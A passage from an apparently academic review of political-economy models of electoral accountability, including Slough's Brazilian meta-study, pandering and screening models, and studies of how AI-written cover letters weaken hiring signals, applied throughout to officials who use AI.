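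Slough tests the model on Brazilian municipalities with what the paper calls a theoretically structured meta-study. Slough takes several earlier studies that measured different things and checks whether each result varies with bureaucratic quality as the model predicts. An ordinary meta-analysis, by contrast, averages many estimates of the same quantity. Slough measures bureaucratic quality by the average education of the people who work in a municipality's administration.

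The first test uses federal audits of municipalities that the government picks by lottery. In 448 cases, mayors had diverted an average of 6.2% of the audited money, though the median was 1.9%. Where bureaucratic quality was one standard deviation higher, the diverted share was 1.4 percentage points lower, or more than a fifth of the average. The second test compares first-term mayors with second-term mayors, who could not run again. Second-term mayors diverted more, but only where bureaucratic quality was low. This pattern would be expected if mayors with better bureaucrats invest even when they can't be re-elected.

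The third test, about voters, used a national survey covering 140 municipalities. Respondents read about a hypothetical mayor of another city, and some also read that an audit had found no bribes for city contracts. The audit result improved their opinion of the mayor only in the third of municipalities with the weakest bureaucracies. It made no detectable difference elsewhere, which fits the idea that voters who expect every mayor to behave properly learn little from hearing that one did.

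The last test gave the model weaker support. The model predicts that voters will turn against incumbents only where second-term misconduct is likely, yet incumbents' parties did worse at every level of bureaucratic quality. This is partly because these parties were less likely to run again in places with the best bureaucracies, and the model doesn't cover whether parties run. Where they did run, voters punished them more when bureaucratic quality was low.

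Towns did not get good bureaucracies at random, so some other difference between them may explain these patterns. Slough calculates that a missing factor would need at least four times the predictive power of the strongest factor in the data to explain away the link with corruption. Education is only a proxy for q, and a town's position on the model's scale cannot be measured directly. Slough infers that nearly all Brazilian towns are in the upper part of the scale because most mayors diverted so little.

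Well-educated bureaucrats may simply stop mayors from stealing, a rival explanation that deserves more weight than the paper gives it. Slough rejects it, arguing that second-term mayors would then steal no more than first-term ones. But second-term mayors stole more only where bureaucrats were less educated, and so would be least able to stop them. The survey result also fits this explanation, since voters would expect honest conduct wherever bureaucrats enforce it. If the explanation is right, the benefits of a good bureaucracy come partly from people who restrain the mayor, and a town that replaced them with equally capable software might lose those benefits.

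Slough's paper also reanalyses 11 experiments in eight low- and middle-income countries. The results suggest that voters learn more from information about incumbents where the national bureaucracy is better. This seems to contradict the Brazilian survey, but both could be true if voters learn most where the bureaucracy is of middling quality, above the poorest ones but below the better Brazilian ones.

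### When the helper has a will of its own

In *Fault Lines*, Martin and Raffler (2021) model a politician and a bureaucrat who determine policy together. They find that elections become worse at separating good politicians from bad ones when politicians have incomplete power over policy, because voters don't know whose work they are looking at.

The more often bureaucrats get their way, the less voters can learn about a politician from the policy they see. Suppose half of politicians and half of bureaucrats are good, good ones favor the good policy and bad ones the bad policy, and the bureaucrat gets his way 20% of the time. Voters who see the good policy should think there is a 90% chance that the politician is good. If the bureaucrat gets his way 80% of the time, that chance is only 60%.

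Martin and Raffler tested the theory in survey experiments with nearly 9,000 citizens and local officials in Uganda. Respondents gave politicians more of the responsibility for performance when they thought politicians had more power relative to bureaucrats. When they believed bureaucrats were responsible, they were less likely to expect performance to affect the incumbent's vote share. The experiments don't show how respondents voted.

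Slough replies that the result holds only at some levels of bureaucratic quality. When only able politicians fund the road, relying on a bureaucrat adds noise, and voters would learn more by watching the politician directly. When less able politicians fund it too, voters learn nothing from watching politicians. They can tell the two types apart only because a bureaucrat has to finish the job and works harder under an able politician.

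The two models disagree mainly because their bureaucrats behave differently. Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari (2024), in *The Unelected Hand*, point out that Martin and Raffler's bureaucrats always choose the policy they prefer. Slough's bureaucrats respond to supervision. In Lodato and colleagues' own model, bureaucrats choose strategically, and can help voters by discouraging good politicians from proposing policies that look good but that the politicians know to be worse. An AI system whose output hardly changes with the official who uses it would resemble Martin and Raffler's bureaucrat, and the more it decides, the less voters can learn about the official. If its output depends on the official's questions and corrections, Slough's model is the better guide. A town may well use both kinds at once, such as software that answers routine letters unaided and a system whose budget analysis depends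 on how good the mayor's questions are.

Oversight may also be easier to change than Slough's model allows, since the model treats θ as a lasting trait. Raffler ran a separate field experiment in 260 Ugandan local governments, which she discusses in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview series from EGAP, a network of governance researchers. Local politicians often had limited control over their bureaucracies. Training and financial information led them to monitor more, and services improved, though only where the local leadership did not belong to the ruling party. If officials can likewise learn to check AI output, a well-checked result would be partly evidence of good training. The experiment also suggests that knowing how to supervise isn't enough when an official has little political reason to do it.

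### Choosing who does the work

In the models so far, the politician has had to use whatever bureaucracy he was given. *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability* (Foarta 2022) models a politician who chooses between two agencies, and voters can learn from his choice. One agency is independent of him and efficient at large programmes. The other is under his control and efficient only at small ones, and he gains politically from what it spends, for instance by steering money to firms with connections. He knows how much public spending is needed. Voters don't, but they can see each agency's budget.

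In Foarta's illustrative example, voters and the politician both want 0.45 units of the public good when the need for spending is high, but they disagree about which agency should provide it. Voters want 0.35 units to come from the independent agency, while the politician wants only 0.025 from there and the rest from the agency he controls. When the need is low, voters want 0.08 units and he wants 0.30, all from his own agency. He is therefore tempted to claim that the need is high when it is low, and to spend through the agency he controls.

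Voters do best by making re-election depend on the politician giving the independent agency more money than he would choose to, and by demanding a further shift towards it after he has spent heavily. The drawback is that programmes persist in the independent agency after the need for them has passed. Voters also reward restraint with more freedom later, so a long-serving politician is less constrained, much as in the models where a good early record brings security.

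Foarta's main example is the financial crisis of 2008. The US government first ran its rescue through the Treasury, which answers to the president. As public support for the bailouts collapsed, the government shifted more of the work to the Federal Reserve, the independent central bank. Similarly, after a scandal over federal support for the solar company Solyndra, the government relied less on direct grants for renewable energy and more on tax credits, which leave a president less discretion.

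An official who uses AI is also choosing who does the work. A mayor might have his own office process housing applications with an AI system that it configures in private, even though he could send them to an experienced department. He has then chosen the helper he controls, and voters could reasonably ask why. An AI system under an independent agency, with rules the mayor can't change, would be closer to Foarta's other agency. Whether using AI counts for or against an official should therefore depend a good deal on who sets the system's instructions.

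AI makes the inference harder in two ways. Budgets are public, but an office can use AI without anyone outside knowing, and voters can't base their votes on a choice they don't see. AI may also remove the trade-off that lets voters learn from the choice. Foarta's controllable agency becomes expensive at scale, so voters have reason to be suspicious when a politician assigns it a large programme. Software under his control could handle ten thousand applications for almost the same cost as ten, which would let him defend the arrangement that gives him the most control on grounds of efficiency.

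Foarta's model assumes identical politicians, so it covers only electoral control. It can't show whether an official's choice of helper would also reveal the official's ability.

### Where the analogy fails

Slough's bureaucrat works to avoid being penalized for slacking. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies depend on officials responding to such incentives. Civil servants value promotion and a secure income and want to stay out of jail, so rewards and penalties can steer them. The prospect of a spot check can therefore improve even the work that nobody checks. An AI system has no career to protect, so a mayor who threatens to check its work gets the same draft as one who doesn't. The step from oversight to effort, e = θ, has no counterpart for AI. The mayor has to find and correct the errors,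 which is why oversight in the AI example mattered only through the errors he caught.

Bureaucrats' interests can also hurt voters. Lodato and colleagues cite models in which bureaucrats sabotage reforms or hold back public services. Software has no pay or working conditions to defend in this way, but Schmitz and Bryson warn that it may favour the interests of the company that supplies it.

The analogy is also weak in what it assumes voters know. Slough assumes that voters know how good their bureaucracy is, since they deal with bureaucrats far more often than with politicians, and that its quality changes slowly. The Brazilian data support the second assumption. The correlation between quality in one year and the next was 0.84, and quality did not shift consistently when a new mayor took over. AI systems improve within months, and most voters never deal directly with the one their mayor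 uses. Voters who still believe that oversight raises the share of funded roads that get built from 40% to 80% would put the probability that a successful mayor is able at 0.67, when the correct figure in the AI example is 0.51. Since nearly all funded roads get built in that example, these voters would overrate able and weak mayors alike. A new mayor can also change the software in his first week, so its quality depends partly on his choice, and a voter who knew which system he had picked would learn something about his judgement.

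A civil servant can also refuse an instruction. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services stay stable partly because their staff have different moral outlooks and correct one another. Some question instructions, and a few blow the whistle. Developers train AI systems to decline certain requests, but every office that uses the same system gets the same refusals, and an office that dislikes them can look for another supplier.

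Voters lose potential witnesses when software replaces people. A mayor who wants to steer a contract to a friend usually needs several employees to go along, and any of them might talk to a reporter. If software prepares the tender, fewer people know about the favor. Schmitz and Bryson think AI could make public bodies more transparent, because digital systems can keep complete and searchable records of who decided what. But they won't necessarily do so, and in many towns the mayor's own office would decide whether to buy a system that does.

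## Models of screening for values

A mayor can be competent and supervise a good administration closely, yet still run the town for the benefit of his friends, so voters also want to know an official's values. Fearon argued that voters use elections mainly to pick good types, so they may keep an official they have threatened to vote out, even if he is only slightly better than the challenger.

Suppose voters warn their mayor that they will vote him out unless he repairs the main road, and he doesn't repair it. On election day, they still think there is a 51% chance that he shares their values and a 50% chance that the challenger does, so they reelect him. A mayor who foresees this can ignore the warning.

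In the earliest models, all politicians are alike. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) points out that voters in those models don't care whom they elect, which leaves them free to punish failure. When politicians differ, selection can still discipline an official with bad values, because he has to hide them to stay in office.

### Giving up a private gain

*Why do voters elect less qualified candidates?* (Mizuno and Okazawa, 2019) builds on the two-term model in Besley's *Principled Agents?* (2006). In that model, congruent politicians always do what the majority wants, while dissonant ones are tempted by a private gain, such as a favour for giving a road contract to a friend's firm. Voters see what an official did in his first term and re-elect him if he did what they wanted. A dissonant official has no reason to resist the private gain in his second term, because it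 is his last.

In his first term, he gives up a private gain of r if

r < δ(μ + E)

where μ is the average gain he can expect next term, E is what he gets from holding office, and δ is the weight he puts on the future. Lodato and colleagues derive this condition for the case in which politicians decide alone.

Suppose the gain available to a dissonant official in any term is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, averaging 5. If he values next term's benefits at 80% of this term's and office is worth nothing in itself, he gives up any gain below 4 and so imitates a congruent official 40% of the time. If office is instead worth 6.25 in salary and standing, he gives up any gain below 9 and imitates a congruent official 90% of the time.

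Voters who see good conduct have to allow for the chance that a dissonant official is imitating a congruent one. If π is the share of politicians who are congruent and γ is how often voters expect dissonant ones to imitate them, good conduct raises the probability that an official is congruent from π to π/(π + (1 − π)γ). If π is 0.5, the probability rises to 0.71 when voters expect dissonant officials to imitate 40% of the time, but only to 0.53 when they expect 90%.

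More imitation therefore strengthens control and weakens selection. If 40% of dissonant officials imitate congruent ones, 70% of first-term officials serve the voters. If voters replace the others with newcomers drawn at random, 65% of office-holders in the next term are congruent. If 90% imitate, the figures are 95% and 53%. The increase benefits voters overall because a dissonant official who imitates is certain to serve them this term, while a newcomer replacing him would have only a 50% chance of being congruent. Voters would lose from the extra imitation only if the second term mattered more than twice as much as the first.

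### Deeds and words

In that model, a dissonant official can look congruent only by doing what voters want. Many officials can do so more easily by talking as a congruent official would. The mayor steers the contract to his friend and gives a moving speech about fair tenders. If the details of the contract come out only after the election, voters have to judge him on the speech.

The table compares the two kinds of imitation. In the rows for words, dissonant officials always take the private gain, and voters see only what the officials say.

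| How dissonant officials imitate | Belief that an official who looks good is congruent | First-term officials who serve voters | Second-term officials who serve voters | Terms of good conduct, out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In deeds, 40% of the time | 0.71 | 70% | 65% | 1.35 |
| In deeds, 90% of the time | 0.53 | 95% | 53% | 1.48 |
| In words, 40% of the time | 0.71 | 50% | 65% | 1.15 |
| In words, 90% of the time | 0.53 | 50% | 53% | 1.03 |

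When an official with bad values acts like one with good values, voters don't learn which type he is, but they do get a term of good conduct. If he only talks like one, they learn just as little and don't get that benefit. A voter who considers only how well he can tell the types apart would miss this difference, because his beliefs are the same in both cases.

Voters can learn about an official's values from words only if a dissonant official would find those words harder to produce. Maskin and Tirole note that a non-binding campaign promise is worthless, since every candidate will make whichever promise wins votes. But an official who answered several hundred letters with evident knowledge of each case, or kept a consistent position on housing through four years of motions, once had to care about the subject or employ people who did. An AI system can now do much of this work for an official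 who doesn't care.

AI does much less to reduce the sacrifice that good deeds require. A mayor who refuses to steer a contract to his friend's firm gives up the same reward whether a person or an AI system drafts the tender, and an official who votes against a powerful donor sacrifices as much as before. The exceptions are deeds that mainly take time. An official who has no interest in lost pension payments may still let an AI system chase them, and his constituents get their money.

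Officials may also behave worse when AI makes it easy to produce persuasive justifications. Suppose an AI system can write such a good public-interest case for the friend's firm that voters accept the contract half the time. Giving up the private gain then improves the mayor's chance of re-election by only half as much as before. In the example where he gave up any gain below 9, he now gives up only gains below 4.5, and the share of first-term officials who serve the voters falls from 95% to about 73%.

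Voters can protect themselves by ignoring officials' words and judging only their deeds. In the table, choosing an official at random gives one term of good conduct out of two, so voters who had only words to judge by would lose at most 0.15 of a term if words became useless. The loss is larger for officials whose job consists mostly of words. A backbench member of parliament with no budget and a party whip to obey gives voters few deeds to judge.

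### Doing what is popular

Officials who share the voters' values may also hide what they think. They pander when they choose a policy that voters currently favour, knowing that another would serve voters better. Snyder (2011) describes a case from 1950, when Governor Earl Warren of California faced a hard re-election campaign against an opponent who warned of Communist infiltration. Warren proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that he was not a Communist. Seven months earlier he had denounced such an oath for university teachers, and his later writings show that he expected the law not to work and thought it violated the spirit of the First Amendment.

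Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts (2001), in *Leadership and Pandering*, explain pandering, or choosing a popular policy despite believing it is wrong, by an official's wish to look competent. An able official has better information about which policy will work. Voters lean towards one policy beforehand, so an official who chooses the other risks looking misinformed. Whether he panders depends on his competence, the quality of the challenger and how likely voters are to learn the policy's consequences before the election. If they are likely to learn them, he may do better by choosing an unpopular policy that works. In the model, an official may also do the reverse of pandering and choose a policy that is both unpopular and wrong, in order to look better informed than voters.

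In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials pander to show that their values are right. Officials know which of two options is best for the public. Congruent officials prefer that option, and dissonant officials prefer the other one. Voters know only which option is more likely to be best. Suppose 60% of officials are congruent and the popular option is right 70% of the time. If officials follow their own preferences, voters who see the popular choice should raise their estimate of the probability that the official is congruent from 0.60 to 0.78, and voters who see the unpopular choice should lower it to 0.39. A congruent official who does the right but unpopular thing therefore loses his job.

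Officials who value staying in office more than making their own choice today will pander by taking the popular option, so voters learn nothing about their values. Maskin and Tirole find that elections then do worse than the better of two alternatives, a referendum or an official whom voters cannot remove. Pandering can also hurt minorities, because an official who wants the majority's votes may choose the option they favour even when he knows that option will impose heavy losses on a minority.

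Officials have less reason to pander when voters may learn before the election which option was right. Suppose officials value another term one and a half times as much as making their preferred choice. By Maskin and Tirole's formulas, universal pandering can then persist only if the chance that voters learn in time is at most one in six. If that chance is above two in three, all such officials can be expected to choose what is best for the public, whatever their own values. Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the officials are trying to please voters as they will be once they know more. It controls officials very well, but voters can't use it to select those who share their values, because all the officials act alike.

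### Better forecasts and better advice

An official has to know what is popular before he can pander. Maskin and Tirole note that a politician who isn't sure will pay for polls if they are cheap enough, and that in their model this spending is a waste for society. National leaders have long had polls on the main questions, but a mayor has none on whether people in one district would accept a bus lane. An AI system that predicts opinion could give him a guess for almost nothing.

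A small extension of the model shows how accurate a forecast of voters' opinion must be before an official panders to it. Suppose he values another term at 1.5 and his own choice at 1. He prefers one option, the forecast indicates that voters favour the other, and voters re-elect whoever chooses what they favour. If the forecast is right 75% of the time, following it raises his chance of re-election from 25% to 75%. That gain is worth 0.75 to him, less than his own choice, so he does as he thinks best. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the gain is worth 1.2 and he panders. He starts to pander at an accuracy of about 83%. Better forecasts would thus spread pandering to small local questions on which officials used to follow their own judgement because they had nothing else to follow. They make no difference to an official who values his own choice more than another term.

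AI advice about the policy itself has the opposite effect. In an extension of their model, Maskin and Tirole suppose that officials must make an effort to find out which option is right. Suppose the right choice is worth 10 to a congruent official, the popular option is right 70% of the time, and a proper study takes time and effort equivalent to a loss of 2. The study lets him correct a mistake 30% of the time, which is worth 3 on average, so he would do it if his job were secure. But an elected official who acts on the study also loses his seat 30% of the time. If another term is worth 7 to him, his expected loss is 2.1, which exceeds the study's net benefit of 1, so he skips the study and does what is popular. If AI reduces the effort to 0.5, the net benefit rises to 2.5, so he does the study and follows it.

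This official keeps the advice to himself, but it could change how voters judge him if they also saw it and regarded it as expert. Drawing on a model by Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts, Snyder explains that voters re-elect an official who made a popular choice unless someone proves him wrong, but re-elect one who made an unpopular choice only if someone proves him right. A trusted AI assessment published before the election could supply that proof. For the official who values another term at 1.5, an assessment that settled which choice was right one time in five would be enough to end universal pandering.

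However, the assessment would have to come from somebody other than the official. His own office can reword its question until the answer suits him, and voters who know this will give the answer little weight. Mistakes in the assessment can also affect how he acts. In a study of the news media, Ashworth and Shotts found that honest but fallible commentary can increase pandering, because an official with a sound but unpopular plan fears that commentators will wrongly condemn it. Commentators who criticise only when the evidence is overwhelming can sometimes reduce pandering, because he is then more willing to risk the plan. An AI system that graded every council decision might therefore make councillors more timid than one that flagged only clear errors.

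AI could also make it easier for voters to check whether policies worked. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, models voters who decide when to make the effort to learn this. When the effort is moderate, they generally check unpopular policies more than popular ones. This can encourage an official to act on what he knows, but a strong incumbent may instead choose a safe policy that nobody will check. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue more generally that officials adjust to what voters know, so better information may lead to worse policy or leave voters with less evidence for deciding which officials to keep. Prat's distinction also applies here, since an AI tool that reports officials' actions but not the results would add to the pressure to conform.

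### An adviser who can overrule the official

Lodato and colleagues find that a bureaucrat with some power of his own can prevent pandering. In their model, a politician and a bureaucrat each propose a policy, and when they disagree, the bureaucrat's is adopted with probability λ. Voters see only which policy is adopted. Good politicians and bureaucrats want the policy that fits the circumstances, while bad ones want one that benefits a special interest, such as a tax cut for large companies. Sometimes the tax cut is the right policy, but a good politician may pander by avoiding it because voters would think he serves the companies.

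A good politician has two reasons to pander: he enjoys office, and if he loses it, a bad successor may do damage next term. The second reason weakens as the bureaucrat becomes more powerful, because the politician then has less influence over what happens next term even if he wins. Suppose the wrong policy always lowers voters' welfare by 1, half of politicians are good, either policy is equally likely to be right, and the next term counts as much as this one. By the paper's formula, a good politician panders if office is worth at least 1 − 0.25(1 − λ) to him, where λ is the bureaucrat's power. If office is worth 0.8, he panders when the bureaucrat has no power and stops once λ exceeds 0.2.

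Giving the bureaucrat more power than that is risky, because he may also serve special interests and voters can't remove him. An intermediate level of influence can therefore be best for voters, and in some cases the best level is just enough to stop pandering. More bureaucratic influence can improve accountability in this model even when bureaucrats are more likely than politicians to be corrupt.

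An AI assistant in the mayor's office wouldn't have this effect. The mayor can reject its draft or tell it to argue for the popular option, so its λ is close to zero. An AI system would resemble the bureaucrat only if the mayor couldn't bypass it. For example, a council might bind itself to follow a system's ranking of road repairs in a fixed share of cases. The council would then have to worry about the values behind the ranking, and if many councils bought the same system, a fault in those values would affect all of them.

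### Whose values are in the text

An AI system's leanings can enter an official's work even if the system has no formal power. Researchers have measured a slant in congressional text written by AI, so voters who read such text may already be judging a mixture of the official's values and the AI's.

Suppose two candidates are at −1 and +1 on a left-right scale, and both let an AI system that leans slightly left, at −0.4, supply half of what their speeches express. Their speeches will then be at −0.7 and +0.3. A voter who doesn't know about the system will take the second candidate for a moderate. A voter who knows the system's leaning and its share of the speeches can work out the candidates' own positions, but voters seldom know either. The speeches are also only half as far apart as the candidates, so any other noise in the speeches hides more of the difference between them.

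How much the mixture harms voters depends on which decisions the official will make without the system. If AI shapes only his speeches and he votes as he likes, they elect a man at +1 who sounded like +0.3. If he also relies on it for his decisions, they will get roughly +0.3, and judging the mixture is quite sensible. But a type is supposed to be a lasting trait, and the mixture lasts only until the supplier updates the system or the office changes supplier.

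Voters also can't select against the AI system's share of the mixture if every candidate uses the same system. Electing the challenger replaces only the official's share. In Lodato and colleagues' model, the bureaucrat also stays on whoever wins, though unlike the AI system, he serves only one government.

### When voters prefer the weaker candidate

Voters don't always want the most competent official they can get. Mizuno and Okazawa cite a survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election, in which 65% of respondents agreed that Hillary Clinton understood policies better than Donald Trump and only 12% agreed with the reverse. Mizuno and Okazawa show that voters can have good reason to choose a candidate they know to be less competent, even one who is no more likely to share their values.

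Competence protects an official from punishment, so a competent official gains less from behaving well. Suppose only 20% of politicians are congruent, competence is worth 1 to voters in each term, and the policy voters want is worth 4. One challenger in four is competent. A competent mayor who takes a private gain reveals that he is dissonant, but he is still worth 1 to voters, while an incompetent newcomer is worth an expected 0.8 (20% of 4). The mayor therefore has a 25% chance of losing, since only a competent challenger can beat him. Good conduct would guarantee his re-election, so it raises his chance by 25 percentage points. An incompetent mayor loses to every challenger if he misbehaves but beats the incompetent ones if he behaves well, so good conduct raises his chance by 75 points.

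For private gains of middling size, the dissonant mayor therefore behaves if he is incompetent and misbehaves if he is competent. Over two terms, voters receive a payoff of about 5 if they first elect the incompetent candidate and 3.8 if they first elect the competent one. In Mizuno and Okazawa's model, voters are more likely to do better with the incompetent candidate when they disagree sharply over policy, and less likely to when good challengers are common or office is so attractive that everybody behaves in order to keep it. Distrust of able politicians can also be self-fulfilling. If only voters who value competence above all would elect an able candidate, he can infer from winning that they will forgive a good deal of misbehavior, which gives him more reason to misbehave.

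AI might strengthen voters' control over officials' conduct by making ability matter less. If it helps weak officials more than able ones, and voters know this, competence may be worth only 0.5 to them instead of 1. The able mayor who takes the private gain then offers voters less than the incompetent newcomer's 0.8, so he loses to any challenger. AI that widens differences in ability would give able officials more protection. Voters in this model judge competence by careers and education, which AI doesn't hide, so AI affects the outcome only by changing how much competence is worth to them.

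### Trust in politicians generally

All these calculations assume that voters know what share of politicians are good, but real voters are unsure of it and disagree about it. Lockwood and Le (2026), in *Trust in Political Institutions and Electoral Accountability*, treat trust as a voter's belief about the pool of challengers. Voters then learn from an official's conduct both about him and about politicians in general. This reduces his reward for behaving well, because his good conduct also improves voters' opinion of other politicians, which makes them more willing to replace him.

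This effect is stronger when voters are less certain what share of politicians are good. Suppose two young citizens both believe that half are good, one tentatively and the other with some confidence. By the paper's formula, learning that the incumbent is good might raise the first citizen's estimate of the pool to 0.67 and the second's to only 0.53. The incumbent's lead over an unknown challenger is therefore smaller with the first citizen. Lockwood and Le prove that bad politicians behave better when voters' beliefs are more certain, and worse when voters disagree more about how far to trust politicians.

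If it becomes common knowledge that machines write many officials' speeches and letters, voters may become less certain how many politicians mean what they say, and those who follow the subject may come to disagree about this with those who don't. In the model, either change would weaken voters' control over officials, even if no politician became worse. It would also reduce pandering, because the same reward drives both control and pandering. If half of politicians are good and the action voters reward is the right one more than two-thirds of the time, voters lose more from weaker control over first-term officials than they gain from less pandering by them.

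A fall in the average level of trust has less predictable effects. Good conduct changes few minds when voters already trust nearly every politician or hardly any, so politicians gain most from behaving well when trust is somewhere in between. Lockwood and Le apply this to civic education. In their simulations, making voters' beliefs more precise raises voters' welfare, but raising trust among the least trusting can lower it, because trusting voters also re-elect more bad incumbents. The same reasoning suggests that voters would benefit more from accurate information about how officials use AI than from reassurance about it.

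## Evidence from hiring and other work where AI hides ability

The models do not determine how much ability still shows in work that AI helped produce. Researchers have begun to measure this for job applicants, whose position resembles an official's. An employer judges from a cover letter how well an applicant would do the job, without having seen him write it. A voter does much the same with a speech or a reply from an official's office.

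Economists usually explain the value of such letters with a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973. A letter that engages closely with a job takes time and thought, and able applicants need less of both. If the extra effort is worthwhile only for them, careful letters will come mostly from able people, even when the job involves no writing. AI threatens this by letting everyone produce a careful letter with almost no effort.

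### What a cover letter was worth

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers around the world apply with a price and a brief letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through that period, in November 2022.

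Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade each letter's fit to the job using nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and a letter scored zero on them if it nearly copied another by the same applicant. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

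Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average helped an applicant as much as cutting his price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $150. Employers had good reason to value such letters, because they were evidence of care that employers couldn't observe. The platform recorded how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying, which averaged a minute and a half. Workers who took longer wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

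After ChatGPT, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and letters written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9. A letter one standard deviation better was now worth only $14.85, even though a standard deviation represented a much larger difference in score than before. Among hired workers, a better letter no longer predicted better work. The time a worker had spent still predicted it almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letter. Among workers who used the platform's tool, those who spent longer got slightly lower scores.

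The letters' scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still see differences, but those differences were a weaker guide to who would do the job well. In the worked example of officials who use AI, the unpredictable part of AI's contribution had the same effect.

### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without informative letters. Employers in the simulation know only each applicant's price and a few visible facts, such as reputation on the platform. They hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than they would with informative letters, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

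These figures describe a simulated market in which writing carries no information and nothing else has changed, including how productive workers are. They don't measure what happened after ChatGPT arrived, when employers still gave some weight to a well-tailored letter. The simulation also relies on an estimate of ability, since Galdin and Silbert could not observe it directly. They inferred it from workers' prices and the effort workers put into applying, assuming that this effort is easier for able workers.

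The simulated loss is large partly because employers had little other evidence of ability. The visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, so employers who chose more by price ended up with weaker workers. Able workers with the highest costs suffered most, with employers hiring them 24% less often. If the ablest workers had also been the cheapest, losing the letters would have done much less harm.

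### What employers did when everyone could write well

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around 19 April 2023, when it launched a tool that writes a tailored letter with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how much a letter's wording overlapped with the job post's.

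The tool improved letters, and it helped weak writers most. A worker whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation better than average gained about half as much as the average worker. About 17% of letters after the launch came from the tool. Employers on the site call back an applicant by opening a private conversation. Across the market, the extra chance of a callback that went with a better-tailored letter fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. When choosing whom to call back, employers gave 22% more weight to a score based on workers' past reviews.

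These changes are differences between the months before and after the launch, so other events, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a month earlier, could have contributed to them. Cui and colleagues could compare workers with and without access to the tool, but only to measure its effect on a worker's own letters and callbacks. That comparison can't isolate the tool's effect on how employers read letters in general.

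The first version of the paper, from September 2025, reported almost the same fall in the value of tailoring for callbacks (51%), but only a 5% rise in the weight on past reviews. The latest version also makes a more tentative claim that the tool helped the workers who used it. It estimates that using the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by 44%, but describes this as only suggestive, because the result may not hold if trends in callbacks already differed between workers with and without access.

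Workers who did not use the tool also lost out. The value of tailoring fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of those other workers had probably used ChatGPT, but employers could not reliably tell who had, so they trusted all well-tailored letters less. Voters may discount speeches that an official still writes himself for the same reason.

Employers who had already hired someone on the platform cut the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for employers who had not. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers noticed the change more because they knew what applications used to look like.

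AI-assisted letters may still show some evidence of care. Most workers sent the tool's draft within a minute, but better writers spent longer editing. When a worker spent about three minutes longer on one draft than on another, his chance of winning that job was higher by two-thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted letters. The editing may not have caused the difference, since people probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

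*Labor market signals* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why an unedited draft has so little effect. In two field experiments, AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the improved letters brought no more interview invitations. The gains were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

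### When AI helps experts more

AI can also make ability easier to see. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business plan, as

s = a + e + b + ε

where a is effort, e is expertise, b is the boost the writer gets from AI, and ε is luck. The boost differs from person to person, and the reader can't see it. Whether AI helps or hurts the reader depends mainly on how the boost is related to expertise.

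The paper illustrates this with a case in which expertise and luck each have a variance of 1 and the boost from AI has a variance of 2. Without AI, expertise accounts for half of the variation in pitches. If AI helps experts and novices equally on average, that share falls to a quarter, and writers become harder to judge because the reader doesn't know how much AI helped each one. If each extra unit of expertise brings half a unit less help, the share falls to 8%. It rises above half only if each extra unit brings at least 0.62 units more help.

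Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators. Some writers had worked in data science or management consulting and applied for jobs in both fields. Others had been entrepreneurs in retail or education and pitched new businesses in both. Each writer was therefore an expert in one field and a novice in the other. They wrote each application or pitch unaided and then revised it with ChatGPT. The evaluators, who had experience of hiring or investing in the field, estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew which texts had involved ChatGPT.

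ChatGPT raised evaluators' average rating of the pitches slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and made the ratings more alike. Evaluators' average estimate of the share of writers who were experts stayed at 45%, but they found it harder to tell which writers those were. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that screening errors rose by 4 to 9%. Evaluators also said they would pay 6 to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check.

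The size of the increase depends on how one measures errors. Evaluators' uncertainty rose by about 4%, and their squared errors rose by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Even without AI, evaluators did worse than if they had given every writer a 50% chance of being an expert, which would have produced an average squared error of 0.25. They could hardly use the information in the texts, so AI could not take much usable information away. The loss might be larger where people read texts more skilfully.

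Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped novices more than experts, and errors rose by nearly a fifth on the logarithmic measure. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and errors fell by about a sixth. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts with limited English still knew the vocabulary of their field, so they could question and correct ChatGPT's drafts better than novices could. The evidence that screening improved is weaker than the evidence about whom ChatGPT helped more, because evaluators' uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

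The same AI system could make some of an official's work more revealing of ability and the rest less so. A minister who knows the pension system may get a much better speech on pensions from an AI system than a colleague who doesn't, because she asks for the right comparison and spots the wrong figure. Her knowledge would make little difference to a welcome speech at a school. An estimate from one kind of text may therefore not apply to another.

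### How people change what they do

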